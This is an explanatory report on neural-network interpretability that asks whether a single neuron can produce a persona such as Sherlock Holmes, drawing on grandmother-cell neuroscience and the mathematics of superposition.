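# Can one neuron control a persona? Single-neuron and distributed representation of traits in neural networks

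## What a neuron is and what it adds to a model

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It can write in many voices, and if asked to answer as Sherlock Holmes, it will usually do a passable imitation. Some of the network's internal numbers must differ between that reply and an ordinary one, and researchers in interpretability (the study of what goes on inside neural networks) disagree about how few do. The simplest version of the question is whether a single neuron, among hundreds of thousands, makes the model speak as Sherlock Holmes.

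A single neuron could plausibly control a persona. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) describes one neuron that responds to Donald Trump and another that responds to the Titanic. But a neuron that responds to Trump need not make a model talk like Trump, because what a neuron responds to can differ from what its output does to the model.

### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the residual stream as this running sum of the outputs of every component so far.

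Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens: it is how the vector for "he" can pick up something from a "Holmes" twenty words earlier. The feed-forward part, or MLP (for "multi-layer perceptron"), works on each token's vector separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as

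$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left( \text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k \right)$$

where $h_0$ is the vector the token started with. After the last layer the model multiplies the stream by one more matrix, the unembedding, and gets a score for every token in its vocabulary. The higher the score, the likelier that token is to come next.

The neurons are inside the MLP term. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) defines a neuron as one hidden unit in the middle of an MLP, whose output is a single number for each token. That number is the neuron's activation. The word "neuron" has also been used more loosely, but recent work mostly uses this definition.

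### One neuron, step by step

Most open models now use gated neurons, and the commonest kind has the name SwiGLU. Such a neuron consists of three vectors, each as long as the residual stream. Training sets them, and after that they stay fixed. Two of them, the gate vector and the input vector, do the reading. The output vector does the writing. ("Reading" is the field's shorthand for taking a dot product: multiply the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and add up the results. A large positive total means that the stream points roughly the same way as the reading vector.)

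Call the stream $x$. The neuron first computes two numbers, $w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x$ and $w_{\text{in}} \cdot x$. The gate number goes through a function called Swish, $\text{Swish}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and squashes large negative ones to almost nothing. The neuron then multiplies the two numbers together to get its activation, multiplies its output vector by the activation, and adds the result to the stream. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, put the whole neuron in one line. It adds

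$$\text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)\; w_{\text{out}}$$

Here is a toy case with a stream of only three coordinates. Let the gate vector be (1, 1, 0), the input vector (0, 2, 1) and the output vector (0.5, 0, −1). The rows show what this neuron does with three different tokens. (In a real model a normalisation step rescales the stream before the neuron reads it; the example leaves that out.)

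| Stream | Gate number | After Swish | Input number | Activation | Neuron adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 1, 0) | 3 | 2.86 | 2 | 5.72 | (2.86, 0, −5.72) |
| (2, −1, 0) | 1 | 0.73 | −2 | −1.46 | (−0.73, 0, 1.46) |
| (−6, 1, 0) | −5 | −0.03 | 2 | −0.07 | (−0.03, 0, 0.07) |

For the top token, the neuron changes the stream from (2, 1, 0) to (4.86, 1, −5.72). For the middle token, the gate is open but the input number is negative, so the neuron subtracts its output vector. For the bottom token, the input number is the same as for the top token, but the gate is nearly closed, so the stream barely changes.

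In every row, the neuron adds a multiple of (0.5, 0, −1). The context determines the size and sign of the multiple, but not the vector itself. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) therefore describes a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector". This tightly limits what any Holmes neuron can do. Speaking as Holmes takes different words at different points in a reply, but the neuron can only add multiples of the same vector at each point. If it produces Holmes, it does so because later layers turn that vector into the right words at the right places.

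The signs also make neurons in real models harder to interpret. Gerstner and Schütze studied a last-layer neuron in OLMo-7B, an open model. The neuron's output vector nearly matches the model's vector for the token "again". From the weights, they expected its two readings to have the same sign most of the time, which would have made the neuron add "again". Instead, 67.7% of its activations had a positive gate number and a negative input number, so the neuron subtracted "again", typically just before adverbs such as "meanwhile" or "instead". The neuron's role became clear from the 17% of activations in which both readings were negative. The strongest of these often came where "again" was a plausible next word, such as after "once". Anyone who had collected only the texts with the largest positive activations would have missed them.

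They could tell that the output vector meant "again" by multiplying it by the unembedding matrix and seeing which tokens got the highest and lowest scores. This works because an output vector has the same length as the stream, so the matrix can be applied to it in the same way. As Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) explain in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, the neuron promotes the highest-scoring tokens and suppresses the lowest-scoring ones. The scores measure only the neuron's direct effect on the next token. They can be a poor guide to a neuron in an early layer, because most of its effect may well run through the layers above it.

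### How many neurons there are

Qwen3-8B, a mid-sized open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, comes up often in this report. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) states that it has 36 layers. Each layer has 12,288 neurons, for a total of 442,368. Every neuron computes an activation for every token, so a text of a hundred tokens produces about 44 million activations. A layer's MLP output is the sum of 12,288 scaled output vectors, one from each neuron.

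There are few enough neurons to test every one. The *Neuron Persona Library* is a public collection of the replies Qwen3-8B gave when asked who it was while each neuron was pushed in turn.

### Directions, features, traits and characters

A direction is a fixed combination of coordinates in some space of activations. A neuron corresponds to a direction in two such spaces, which are easy to confuse. In the space of its layer's 12,288 activations, the neuron's direction has only one nonzero coordinate. In the residual stream, its direction is its output vector, which generally has nonzero values in nearly every coordinate.

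It makes more sense to single out the hidden units than, say, the coordinates of the stream, because the nonlinear step in an MLP acts on each hidden unit separately. Nothing comparable happens to single coordinates of the stream, so one could rotate the whole stream, adjust the weights to match, and have the same model. Barez and colleagues therefore call the hidden units a "privileged basis". In practice, the sets of hidden units that Arora and colleagues found responsible for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B were about a hundred times smaller than the sets they found among the coordinates of the MLP's output.

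A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own state, that the network represents and can use, such as the text being in French or the sentence being about a detective. Barez and colleagues accept that a pattern of activations represents a feature only if the pattern predicts when the property is present and changing the pattern changes what the model does. By this definition, a feature need not correspond to a single neuron. Under the superposition hypothesis, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, using overlapping directions.

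A trait is a special kind of feature, a lasting tendency in how a model behaves over a whole reply or conversation. The examples in Anthropic's work on persona vectors are evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and a tendency to make things up. A persona is a coherent set of traits together with a voice and a self-description, and a character is a persona with a name. Holmes is a character in this sense, and so is the assistant that most people meet. Without intervention, Qwen3-8B answers "Who are you?" with "I am Qwen, a large language model developed by Alibaba Cloud".

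Speaking as Holmes also differs from telling a story in which Holmes speaks. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of how a language model represents the speaker, compares the two using sparse autoencoders, a tool described below. It found that the assistant and an assigned role share a core set of features that characters in a narrated story lack. So a neuron that activates whenever the model writes Holmes's dialogue in a story might have little to do with the model speaking as Holmes.

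### Steering, ablation and sparse autoencoders

Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations while it runs, to change its behaviour. In probably the best-known case, described in the newsletter Understanding AI, Anthropic added a "Golden Gate Bridge" vector to its chatbot Claude's internal representation of every word. Claude then mentioned the bridge in its answers whatever the user had asked. Pushing a neuron is also steering, but the choice of vector is far more restricted because it has to be that neuron's output vector.

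In ablation, an experimenter switches off a neuron or a direction and looks at what the model loses. The experimenter can set the activation to zero or to its average over many texts. Arora and colleagues mostly use the average, because zero may be a value that the rest of the network rarely receives.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. Each direction in the list is called a latent. The Golden Gate Bridge vector was one of these latents, so it was a direction over many coordinates rather than a single neuron.

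### What "a neuron for Holmes" can mean

"A neuron for X" may mean that the neuron responds to X, that it produces X, or that the model represents X only in that neuron. Each claim needs a different experiment, and one can be true of a neuron when the others are false.

A neuron's reading vectors determine whether it responds to Holmes. To test for this response, researchers run the model over a large amount of text and collect the passages that activate the neuron most strongly. Most named neurons got their names this way. The result depends on the threshold for a strong activation. Cammarata's Trump neuron also activates weakly for MAGA hats and people around Trump, and the Titanic neuron activates weakly for other voyages and the steam engines of the period. It would not be surprising if a Holmes neuron also activated weakly for Watson and Victorian London, and whether to still call it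 a Holmes neuron is partly a matter of judgment.

Whether a neuron makes a model more like Holmes depends on its output vector and on how later layers use its output. The passages that activate the neuron can be a poor guide to this effect. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that adds the token "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. An automatic description of when the neuron activates did not mention "John". A neuron can also weaken what it responds to. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, compared the reading and output vectors of neurons in 12 models and found many that write along a direction they read. Some of these neurons strengthen what they detect, while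 others, called depletion neurons, remove it. Depletion neurons are more typical of the later layers. A depletion neuron for Holmes would activate every time it detected Holmes and make the model less like him.

A neuron may also produce only part of a persona. If it raises the score of the token "Holmes", the model will write the name often, but it won't necessarily claim to live in Baker Street or reason about cigar ash. An experimenter can also activate a neuron much more strongly than any text does. If Holmes appears only under such strong activation, the neuron's output vector can trigger a Holmes persona in the later layers, but the neuron may play no part when the model responds to an ordinary request for Holmes.

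The claim that a model represents Holmes in one neuron and nowhere else is by far the strongest, and testing it requires ablation, which means switching the neuron off. If the model can still play Holmes, the claim is false. If it can't, the neuron is necessary, but the knowledge could still be stored elsewhere and depend on that neuron to be used. Avrahamy and colleagues mention neurons in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B that strongly promote one concept, and switching those off degraded what the models could write about it. For single facts, however, Shone and Dunlap found that many neurons usually have to be changed before a model gets the fact wrong. Successful steering doesn't show that a concept is represented in only one place either. Researchers have found one direction in the residual stream that steers a model towards or away from refusing harmful requests, but Barez and colleagues point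 out that the model may also represent refusal in places nobody has examined.

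## One unit per concept or a pattern over many units

Brain scientists argued about whether one cell can stand for one person long before anyone could put the question to a language model. Early builders of neural networks had the same argument about artificial units, and their definitions are still in use. ("Unit" here covers both a brain cell and a hidden unit in a network.)

### Local, sparse and dense codes

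In *Distributed Representations* (1986), Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart call a representation local if the network has one unit for each thing it represents. In a distributed representation, each thing corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. The science writer Carl Zimmer (2009) compares a distributed representation to a football crowd that makes pictures by holding up coloured squares. One person may hold up the same colour for several pictures, so one square isn't enough to identify the picture.

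Whether a code is local or distributed depends on both how many units represent each thing and how many things each unit helps represent. If fifty units all represent Holmes and nothing else, the code is still local, with 49 redundant copies. It becomes distributed when those units also help represent Watson, Dracula and the rules of cricket.

Distributed codes range from sparse to dense, with no sharp line between the two. *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, 2006) measures sparseness by $a$, the fraction of all represented things that a unit responds to. If there are $U$ things, a local code has $a = 1/U$ and a fully dense code has $a = 1/2$. In a sparse distributed code, each unit responds to more than one thing but only to a small fraction of them. The latents of a sparse autoencoder are far towards the sparse end. *Scaling Monosemanticity*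 (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million latents, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token.

A code is local or distributed only relative to a particular set of things it represents. *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* (Plaut and McClelland, 2010) illustrates this with a classic model of reading that has a layer of letter units below a layer of word units. The letter layer is a local code for letters, since it has one unit for "t" in first position, one for "i" in second position and so on. It is also a distributed code for words, because "time" activates four letter units, each of which is also used for other words. Similarly, a neuron could be a local code for Victorian diction and a small part of a distributed code for Holmes.

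Distributed codes have vastly more capacity. Take 100 units that are each either on or off. A local code can represent 100 things. If each thing has its own set of five active units, the number of possible patterns is

$$\binom{100}{5} = 75{,}287{,}520$$

and if any pattern will do, it is $2^{100}$, or about $1.27 \times 10^{30}$.

| Code | Active units per thing | Things it can represent | Things each unit takes part in | Active units that two random patterns share |
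| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Local | 1 | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| Sparse | 5 | 75,287,520 | 3,764,376 | 0.25 on average |
| Dense | any number, usually near 50 | about 1.27 × 10³⁰ | about 6.3 × 10²⁹ | 25 on average |

Hinton and colleagues attribute the gap to how much information a single unit carries. A unit that is on with probability $p$ carries $-p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ bits. This is 1 bit for a unit that is on half the time, 0.29 bits for one on 5% of the time, and 0.08 bits for one on 1% of the time.

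These counts are upper limits. A network that used all 75 million five-unit patterns would have no protection against errors, because swapping one active unit for an inactive one would always produce the pattern for something else. The counts also assume that only one thing is present at a time. Superposition, the distributed code that matters most for language models, depends on how many things a network can represent at once.

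### What overlap gains and what it costs

Hinton and colleagues value distributed codes more for generalization than for capacity. Their example is a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions.

Suppose that each ape has five active units, three of which are shared by all apes. An output unit adds up the weights from the active units, and a total of 1 means "likes onions". All the weights start at zero. The network learns that chimpanzees like onions by raising each of their five weights by 0.2. Gorillas share three of those units, so they now score 0.6, although the network has learned nothing about gorillas. The network then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, making small corrections until its outputs for all three apes are correct. The weights settle at 0.36 for each of the two units that only chimpanzees have and 0.09 for each shared unit. The gorilla score drops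 to 0.27, which seems a sensible guess if a taste for onions is mostly peculiar to chimpanzees.

In a local code, the gorilla score would stay at zero throughout, because changing the chimpanzee unit's weight does not affect the gorilla unit. A designer can fix this by letting activity spread from each unit to units for similar things. But then each concept activates many units, and Hinton and colleagues admit the result is hard to distinguish from a distributed code.

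Current language models show the same effect with traits. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, found directions for 28 scales, such as kind–cruel and beautiful–ugly, in the vectors that Google's Gemma 3 models assign to words. When they moved a word such as "winter" towards "beautiful", the model also leaned further towards "kind" when asked whether winter was more kind or more cruel. Across the scales, these side effects were proportional to how closely the two directions lined up. The overlap between traits in these models therefore partly reflects which traits go together in human language, and pushing one trait should also move related ones.

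Overlap can even make a code more precise. Suppose units represent the position of a dot, and each unit is on when the dot is inside that unit's circular zone. The pattern changes each time the dot crosses the edge of a zone, and larger zones lead to more crossings. Hinton and colleagues show that with $n$ units, zones of radius $r$ and a space of $k$ dimensions, accuracy is proportional to $n r^{k-1}$. In six dimensions, doubling the radius makes the code 32 times as accurate, even though each unit alone locates the dot less precisely.

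Distributed codes can become ambiguous when several things are present at once. A local code can represent Holmes and Watson together by turning on both units. Suppose a distributed code instead uses five active units for each person, and the two patterns share no units. Ten units are then active, and they can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways. If the network used every possible five-unit pattern to represent a person, the active units would not identify which pair was present. They could if the network used only a small, well-separated selection of patterns.

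Even with one thing at a time, overlap can produce errors, and Hinton and colleagues calculate how often. In their example, a middle layer connects the spelling of a word to its meaning. Each middle unit stands for a set of $w$ words, and each word activates $u$ of these units. An active unit sends a signal to every feature of meaning that any word in its set has. A feature switches on only if all $u$ active units signal it. A wrong feature therefore switches on when, in every one of the $u$ sets, some other word happens to have it. If a share $p$ of all words have the feature, the probability is

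$$f = \left(1 - (1-p)^{\,w-1}\right)^{u}$$

With 20 words in each set and five active units per word, there are four times as many words as middle units. A feature that 20% of words have switches on wrongly 93% of the time, but a feature that 1% of words have does so only 0.016% of the time. Each unit can therefore help represent many words with few errors, as long as each word has only a small fraction of the possible features.

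Damage also has different effects in the two kinds of code. Hinton and colleagues trained a small distributed network with 20 middle units on 20 words. After training, it gave the right meaning 99.9% of the time. Removing one middle unit typically caused slightly more errors on several words, rather than the complete loss of any one word. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made 140 errors, and in 83 of them it produced exactly the meaning of another word. In a local code without spare copies, removing a unit would cause the network to lose one word entirely, with no effect on the other 19.

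This complicates the ablation test for a Holmes neuron. If switching off a neuron barely affects Holmes, the code may be distributed or local with many copies. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to check whether the model also gets slightly worse at playing other characters.

### Grandmother cells

The local view of the brain got its popular name, the "grandmother cell", from a humorous story that the neuroscientist Jerry Lettvin invented for a course at MIT around 1969, according to *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (Gross, 2002). In the story, a neurosurgeon finds some 18,000 brain cells that respond only to a mother, whether she appears in the flesh, upside down or in caricature. He removes all of them from the brain of Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of a Philip Roth novel. Portnoy still understands what a mother is but can't remember his own. The surgeon then turns to grandmother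 cells, which gave the view its name.

Even in Lettvin's joke there are thousands of mother cells, so losing one or two would not matter. The surgeon in the joke also does the right experiment, ablation.

Lettvin didn't know that the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had seriously proposed much the same idea in 1967. Other researchers had found that cells further along the visual pathway respond to more complicated shapes. Konorski suggested that this trend continued up to cells for whole faces, hands and places, which he called gnostic units. He also drew on patients who could no longer recognise one kind of thing after brain damage. Gross and his colleagues soon found cells in monkeys that respond selectively to faces and hands. But most of the face cells respond to many different faces, so it takes a group of them to identify one individual.

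Horace Barlow made the most influential case for informative single cells in *Single Units and Sensation* (1972). He argued that sensory systems are organized to represent as much as possible with the fewest active neurons, but he thought a percept was too rich for one cell to represent. William James had written in 1890 of a "pontifical" cell to which consciousness might be attached. Barlow instead proposed "cardinal" cells, because a church has more cardinals than popes. A small number of these cells would represent each percept, which makes his proposal much closer to a sparse code than to a single "grandmother cell" for each concept.

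### The Jennifer Aniston recordings

The best evidence for something like a grandmother cell came from patients with severe epilepsy. Surgeons had put electrodes into their brains to find where seizures began, and the electrodes also picked up single cells in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory that includes the hippocampus. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from eight of these patients in 21 sessions.

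The researchers usually began in the morning by showing a patient about 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects. They quickly worked out which pictures had produced a response, and in later sessions they showed three to eight different pictures of each of those people or things. Each picture appeared six times, for one second each time. They counted a response only if it exceeded the cell's average background activity by five standard deviations and included at least two spikes between 0.3 and 1 second after the picture appeared.

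The recordings covered 993 units, of which 343 were single cells and 650 were "multi-units", which mix the signals of a few neighbouring cells. A total of 132 units responded to at least one picture, and each of these responded to 2.8% of the pictures on average. Fifty-one of them had an invariant response, meaning that it followed one person or thing across different pictures better than it followed 99 randomly chosen sets of pictures. Thirty-eight responded to particular people, six to landmarks, five to animals and two to food.

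One cell in the hippocampus responded to all seven photographs that showed the actress Jennifer Aniston alone, with an average of 4.85 spikes against a background of 0.02. It did not respond to pictures of her with Brad Pitt, and responded little or not at all to the other people and things among the 87 pictures. In another patient, a cell responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, and her written name. It also responded to her dressed as Catwoman but not to other images of Catwoman. The photographs, the drawing and the written name have no set of shapes or colours in common, so the cell must have been responding to something close to her identity.

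This is strong evidence against a dense code in that part of the brain. It is much weaker evidence for one cell per person, and Quian Quiroga and colleagues reject that conclusion. Eight of the 51 invariant units responded to two different people or things. Each session lasted about half an hour, so it tested only a tiny part of what a patient can recognise. The researchers also found these cells too easily for there to be only one per person. The medial temporal lobe has about a billion neurons. If only one of them responded to each person, the chance of finding even a single match in 21 sessions, with about 47 units and 94 pictures in each, would be roughly one in ten thousand.

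Lettvin's version, with thousands of cells that each respond only to one person, survives that argument. Waydo and colleagues tested it by estimating $a$ from recordings of 1,425 units in 11 patients. They assumed that a cell either responds or does not, and that before the experiment every value of $a$ is equally likely. After a cell has responded to $s$ of $S$ pictures, the probability density for $a$ is

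$$f(a) = (S+1)\binom{S}{s}\,a^{s}(1-a)^{S-s}$$

For a cell that responds to one picture in 100, this curve peaks at 1%. If the patient can recognise 10,000 things, that cell could well respond to about 100 of them, of which the experimenter happened to show only one. Waydo and colleagues then combined all the cells in each session, including those that never responded, and estimated a likely range of 0.2% to 1%.

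The average estimate of 0.54% means that about five million neurons respond to a typical picture. If adults recognise between 10,000 and 30,000 things, each neuron responds to between 50 and 150 of them. The true numbers may be lower, because 0.54% predicts 15.9 responsive units in a typical session and the average was 7.9. The most likely value of $a$, 0.23%, predicts 7.7. It implies that just over two million neurons respond to each picture and that each neuron responds to between 23 and 69 things.

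Dedicated cells fit the data far worse. If each cell responded to only one of 10,000 things, with the cells divided equally between them, a session with 42 units and 88 pictures should yield about 0.4 responsive units. Patients saw mostly familiar faces and places, which may have more cells than average, and Waydo and colleagues treat their estimate as an upper limit partly because of this bias. But familiar things would need around twenty times the average number of cells to explain the data.

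In later recordings, cells of the same kind also responded to associated people. The Aniston neuron responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in the sitcom *Friends* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026, *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*). A cell in another patient responded to both Luke Skywalker and Yoda. Calling these a *Friends* cell and a Jedi cell would preserve the local view, but if concepts can be redrawn that freely, almost any set of responses would count as one concept.

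The recordings also don't establish what the cells do. Quian Quiroga and colleagues note that patients who have lost parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides can generally still perceive images normally. The Aniston cell may therefore have more to do with forming memories about Jennifer Aniston than with recognizing her.

### What counts as one thing

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers made the fullest case for local codes in a 2009 paper, *On the Biological Plausibility of Grandmother Cells*. He argued that a cell's responses to several people don't show whether its code is local, which depends on "whether the neuron codes for more than one thing". In the reading model described above, the letters "blur" also partly activate the unit for "blue" because the words look alike, but that unit still represents only "blue". By the same reasoning, the Aniston cell might respond to Kudrow and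 still represent only Aniston.

Critics had also objected that the brain can't have a spare cell for every new face. In a later blog post, *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, Bowers replies that the theory was only ever about familiar things. That seems right, and it answers a weak objection.

Plaut and McClelland replied that Bowers never defines "codes for". They can best make sense of it as a claim about where knowledge is stored. In the reading model, the knowledge that "time" is a word is stored entirely in the connections of one unit, and without that unit the model no longer treats "time" as a word. This meaning is clear and testable, but not with recordings of activity, which were Bowers's evidence. A cell can respond very selectively whether the knowledge behind the response is in one place or spread over thousands of connections. Likewise, a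 cell that responds to 100 things doesn't prove that the knowledge is spread out.

They also corrected Bowers's suggestion that the 50 to 150 things a cell responds to might all be views of the same person. If so, $a$ would equal $1/U$, and with $a$ at least 0.2%, the patient could recognise at most 500 things in total.

Some of the dispute was about what distributed theories predict. Bowers took them to require dense codes, so that highly selective cells would refute them. Plaut and McClelland deny this, arguing that how dense a code becomes depends on the task. Learning produces denser activity when similar inputs need similar outputs, because this helps generalization. When similar inputs need unrelated outputs, as with faces and names, activity becomes sparser, which avoids confusion. They add a second scale, "perplexity", for how little the things a unit responds to have in common. A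 cell can be very selective and still respond to a handful of unrelated things.

The brain seems to use different codes in different places. A later paper arguing for local codes, *The Theory of Localist Representation and of a Purely Abstract Cognitive System*, claims that nobody has found a dense code anywhere in the brain, but this is hard to reconcile with the measurements. Waydo and colleagues cite cells in one part of the monkey temporal lobe that respond to about 33% of stimuli, and *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (2026) describes neurons in the visual cortex as distributed rather than strongly sparse.

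Plaut and McClelland's most damaging argument uses the example of Bowers recognising a slice of toast, which he presumably did without ever having seen that slice before. A unit for that slice could not have helped him, so a local theory needs a unit for toast in general. But slices differ in their bread, browning and topping, and a single unit for all toast can't represent these differences, some of which matter. Adding units for finer types leaves the same problem, because slices within each type also differ. If every slice ever eaten has its own unit, then recognising a new slice depends on many of those units at once, which is a distributed code. Overlapping patterns avoid the problem because the shared part captures what slices have in common and the rest captures how they differ.

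The argument is weaker for individuals, and Plaut and McClelland concede that someone's grandmother is among the least problematic cases for a local code. By that standard, Sherlock Holmes is a better candidate for a single neuron than sycophancy, because he is one named character, even if films and parodies portray him differently. Sycophancy can mean praising a bad poem, giving way in an argument about arithmetic or agreeing with a stranger's politics, and a model may have to treat each of these differently.

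## Superposition, or how a layer holds more features than dimensions

A language model usually has to represent several features at once. The same token can be part of a French sentence, a quotation, a detective story and a sarcastic remark. Superposition is a distributed code that mostly keeps such features distinguishable, provided that only a small fraction of the possible features are active at once.

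### Overlapping directions

Suppose that a layer has $d$ dimensions and represents $n$ features, with $n$ larger than $d$. The vector $f$ lists the current strength of every feature, and most of its entries are zero. Each feature has its own direction $w_i$, of length 1. The layer's activations are the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature:

$$h = Wf = \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i w_i$$

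The columns of $W$ are the feature directions $w_i$. The dot product of $h$ with $w_i$ gives a reading of feature $i$, which would be exactly $f_i$ if all the directions were perpendicular. But $d$ dimensions have room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, so with more than $d$ features, some directions must overlap. The dot product then also picks up part of every active feature whose direction overlaps with $w_i$, an error called interference.

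The standard readout does two more things to reduce it. It adds a constant to each dot product, called a bias, and then sets negative results to zero:

$$\hat f = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W f + b)$$

ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. It is a cruder version of the Swish function used in current models' neurons. The entry of $W^\top W$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the dot product of $w_i$ and $w_j$. The diagonal entries pass each feature through, and the other entries are interference between features.

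Superposition is a property of feature directions, not of neurons. If two features have perpendicular directions that each lie halfway between two neurons' axes, both neurons respond to both features, but the features don't interfere. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a set of features as superposed only if their directions overlap and some readout can still recover them.

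### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case that Shi and colleagues work through has one dimension and two features, $f_1$ and $f_2$. Each feature is on (1) with probability $p$ and otherwise off (0), independently of the other. Their directions are 1 and −1, so the layer holds the number $h = f_1 - f_2$. The table uses $p = 1\%$, and its last column gives the best linear readout of each feature, which is $p + h/2$ for the first and $p - h/2$ for the second.

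| Features | How often | $h$ | ReLU readout | Best linear readout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 98.01% | 0 | (0, 0) | (0.01, 0.01) |
| (1, 0) | 0.99% | 1 | (1, 0) | (0.51, −0.49) |
| (0, 1) | 0.99% | −1 | (0, 1) | (−0.49, 0.51) |
| (1, 1) | 0.01% | 0 | (0, 0) | (0.01, 0.01) |

The ReLU readout is wrong only when both features are on, which happens with probability $p^2$. Each feature has variance $p(1-p)$, so the share of variance left unexplained is $p/(1-p)$, or about 1%, and it shrinks towards zero as the features get rarer. The linear readout leaves half the variance unexplained however rare the features are, because a straight line cannot be flat for negative $h$ and rise for positive $h$.

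The alternative is to give the dimension to one feature and drop the other. The average squared error is then $p$, or 0.01, compared with $2p^2$, or 0.0002, for sharing. Sharing gives a lower error whenever $p$ is below one half.

Researchers often test for a feature, such as a trait, by fitting a linear readout, known as a linear probe, to the model's activations. A mediocre probe score doesn't show that the model lacks the feature, since a single ReLU might recover it almost perfectly.

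### Three and five features in a plane

Three directions in a plane can be 120 degrees apart: $(1, 0)$, $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and $(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. The dot product of any two is −½. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the three dot products are 1, −½ and −½. The active feature interferes with the other two, but the interference is negative, so ReLU sets it to zero and the readout is exactly (1, 0, 0) without a bias.

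With two features active at strength 1, the dot products are ½, ½ and −1, so the readout identifies the right pair at half strength. With all three active, the directions cancel and $h$ is zero, as it is when nothing is active, so no readout can distinguish the two cases. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this by using the three directions for red, green and blue. A dark red (⅓, 0, 0) and a salmon pink (1, ⅔, ⅔) land on the same point in the plane. If every colour mixes at most two of the three primaries, no two colours share a point, but this rules out salmon, which needs all three.

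The bias becomes useful once some overlaps are positive. Five directions spaced evenly around a circle are 72 degrees apart. If one feature is active at strength 1, the readings are 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the two opposite features. ReLU removes the negative readings but not the positive ones. A bias of −0.31 removes those too, but also lowers the active feature's reading to 0.69. Lengthening all five directions by about 20% and changing the bias to −0.45 brings it back to 1. The small networks that Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained on this problem in *Toy Models of Superposition* also learned slightly negative biases and longer directions. This solution works less well for a weakly active feature, because the bias subtracts as much from it as from a strong one.

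### How small the overlaps can be

In thousands of dimensions, directions can be far closer to perpendicular than 72 degrees. A result known as the Welch bound limits how close. For $n$ directions of length 1 in $d$ dimensions, the largest overlap between any two is at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{n-d}{d(n-1)}}$$

The bound follows from the eigenvalues of $W^\top W$. The diagonal of this matrix consists of $n$ ones, so its eigenvalues add up to $n$. At most $d$ of them are nonzero, because $W$ has only $d$ rows. The sum of their squares is therefore at least $n^2/d$, which it reaches when all $d$ are equal. This sum also equals the sum of the squares of all the entries in the matrix. Subtracting the diagonal leaves at least $n^2/d - n$ for the $n(n-1)$ overlaps, and the largest squared overlap is at least the average. The three directions at 120 degrees meet the bound exactly.

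For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, the bound is about 0.016, which corresponds to an angle of 89.1 degrees. Adding more features barely raises it, because it never exceeds $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 1/64. The bound is only a minimum, so the largest overlap can be higher. A million random directions typically overlap by about 1/64, but the largest overlap among their half a trillion pairs would be about 0.11.

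There is some evidence that overlaps of this size matter in real models. If directions are spread evenly, their squared overlaps average $1/d$, so the loss due to interference should be inversely proportional to the layer's width. Shi and colleagues report that Liu and colleagues (2025) compared open language models of different widths and found that the loss was inversely proportional to width raised to the power 0.91 ± 0.04, where the predicted power was 1. Liu and colleagues treated each vocabulary token as one feature and looked for overlap only in the model's last matrix, so they did not test the intermediate layers.

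Overlap also makes the weights harder to interpret. If a neuron responds to the direction for French, its weights will seem to connect it weakly to every feature whose direction overlaps with that one, whether or not the connection is useful. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call this a central issue for explaining a model's behaviour in general, not just on one example.

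### How many features can be active at once

Small overlaps between pairs of features don't guarantee a clean readout, because interference from many active features adds up. Suppose that $k$ features are active at strength 1 and that every overlap is about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size. If the signs of the overlaps are effectively random, most of the interference cancels and a typical reading is off by about $\sqrt{k/d}$. Getting all $n$ readings right at the same time tightens the limit on $k$ by a factor of $\log n$, to order $d/\log n$. If the signs all agree, the error is about $k/\sqrt{d}$, so $k$ can be only of order $\sqrt{d}$.

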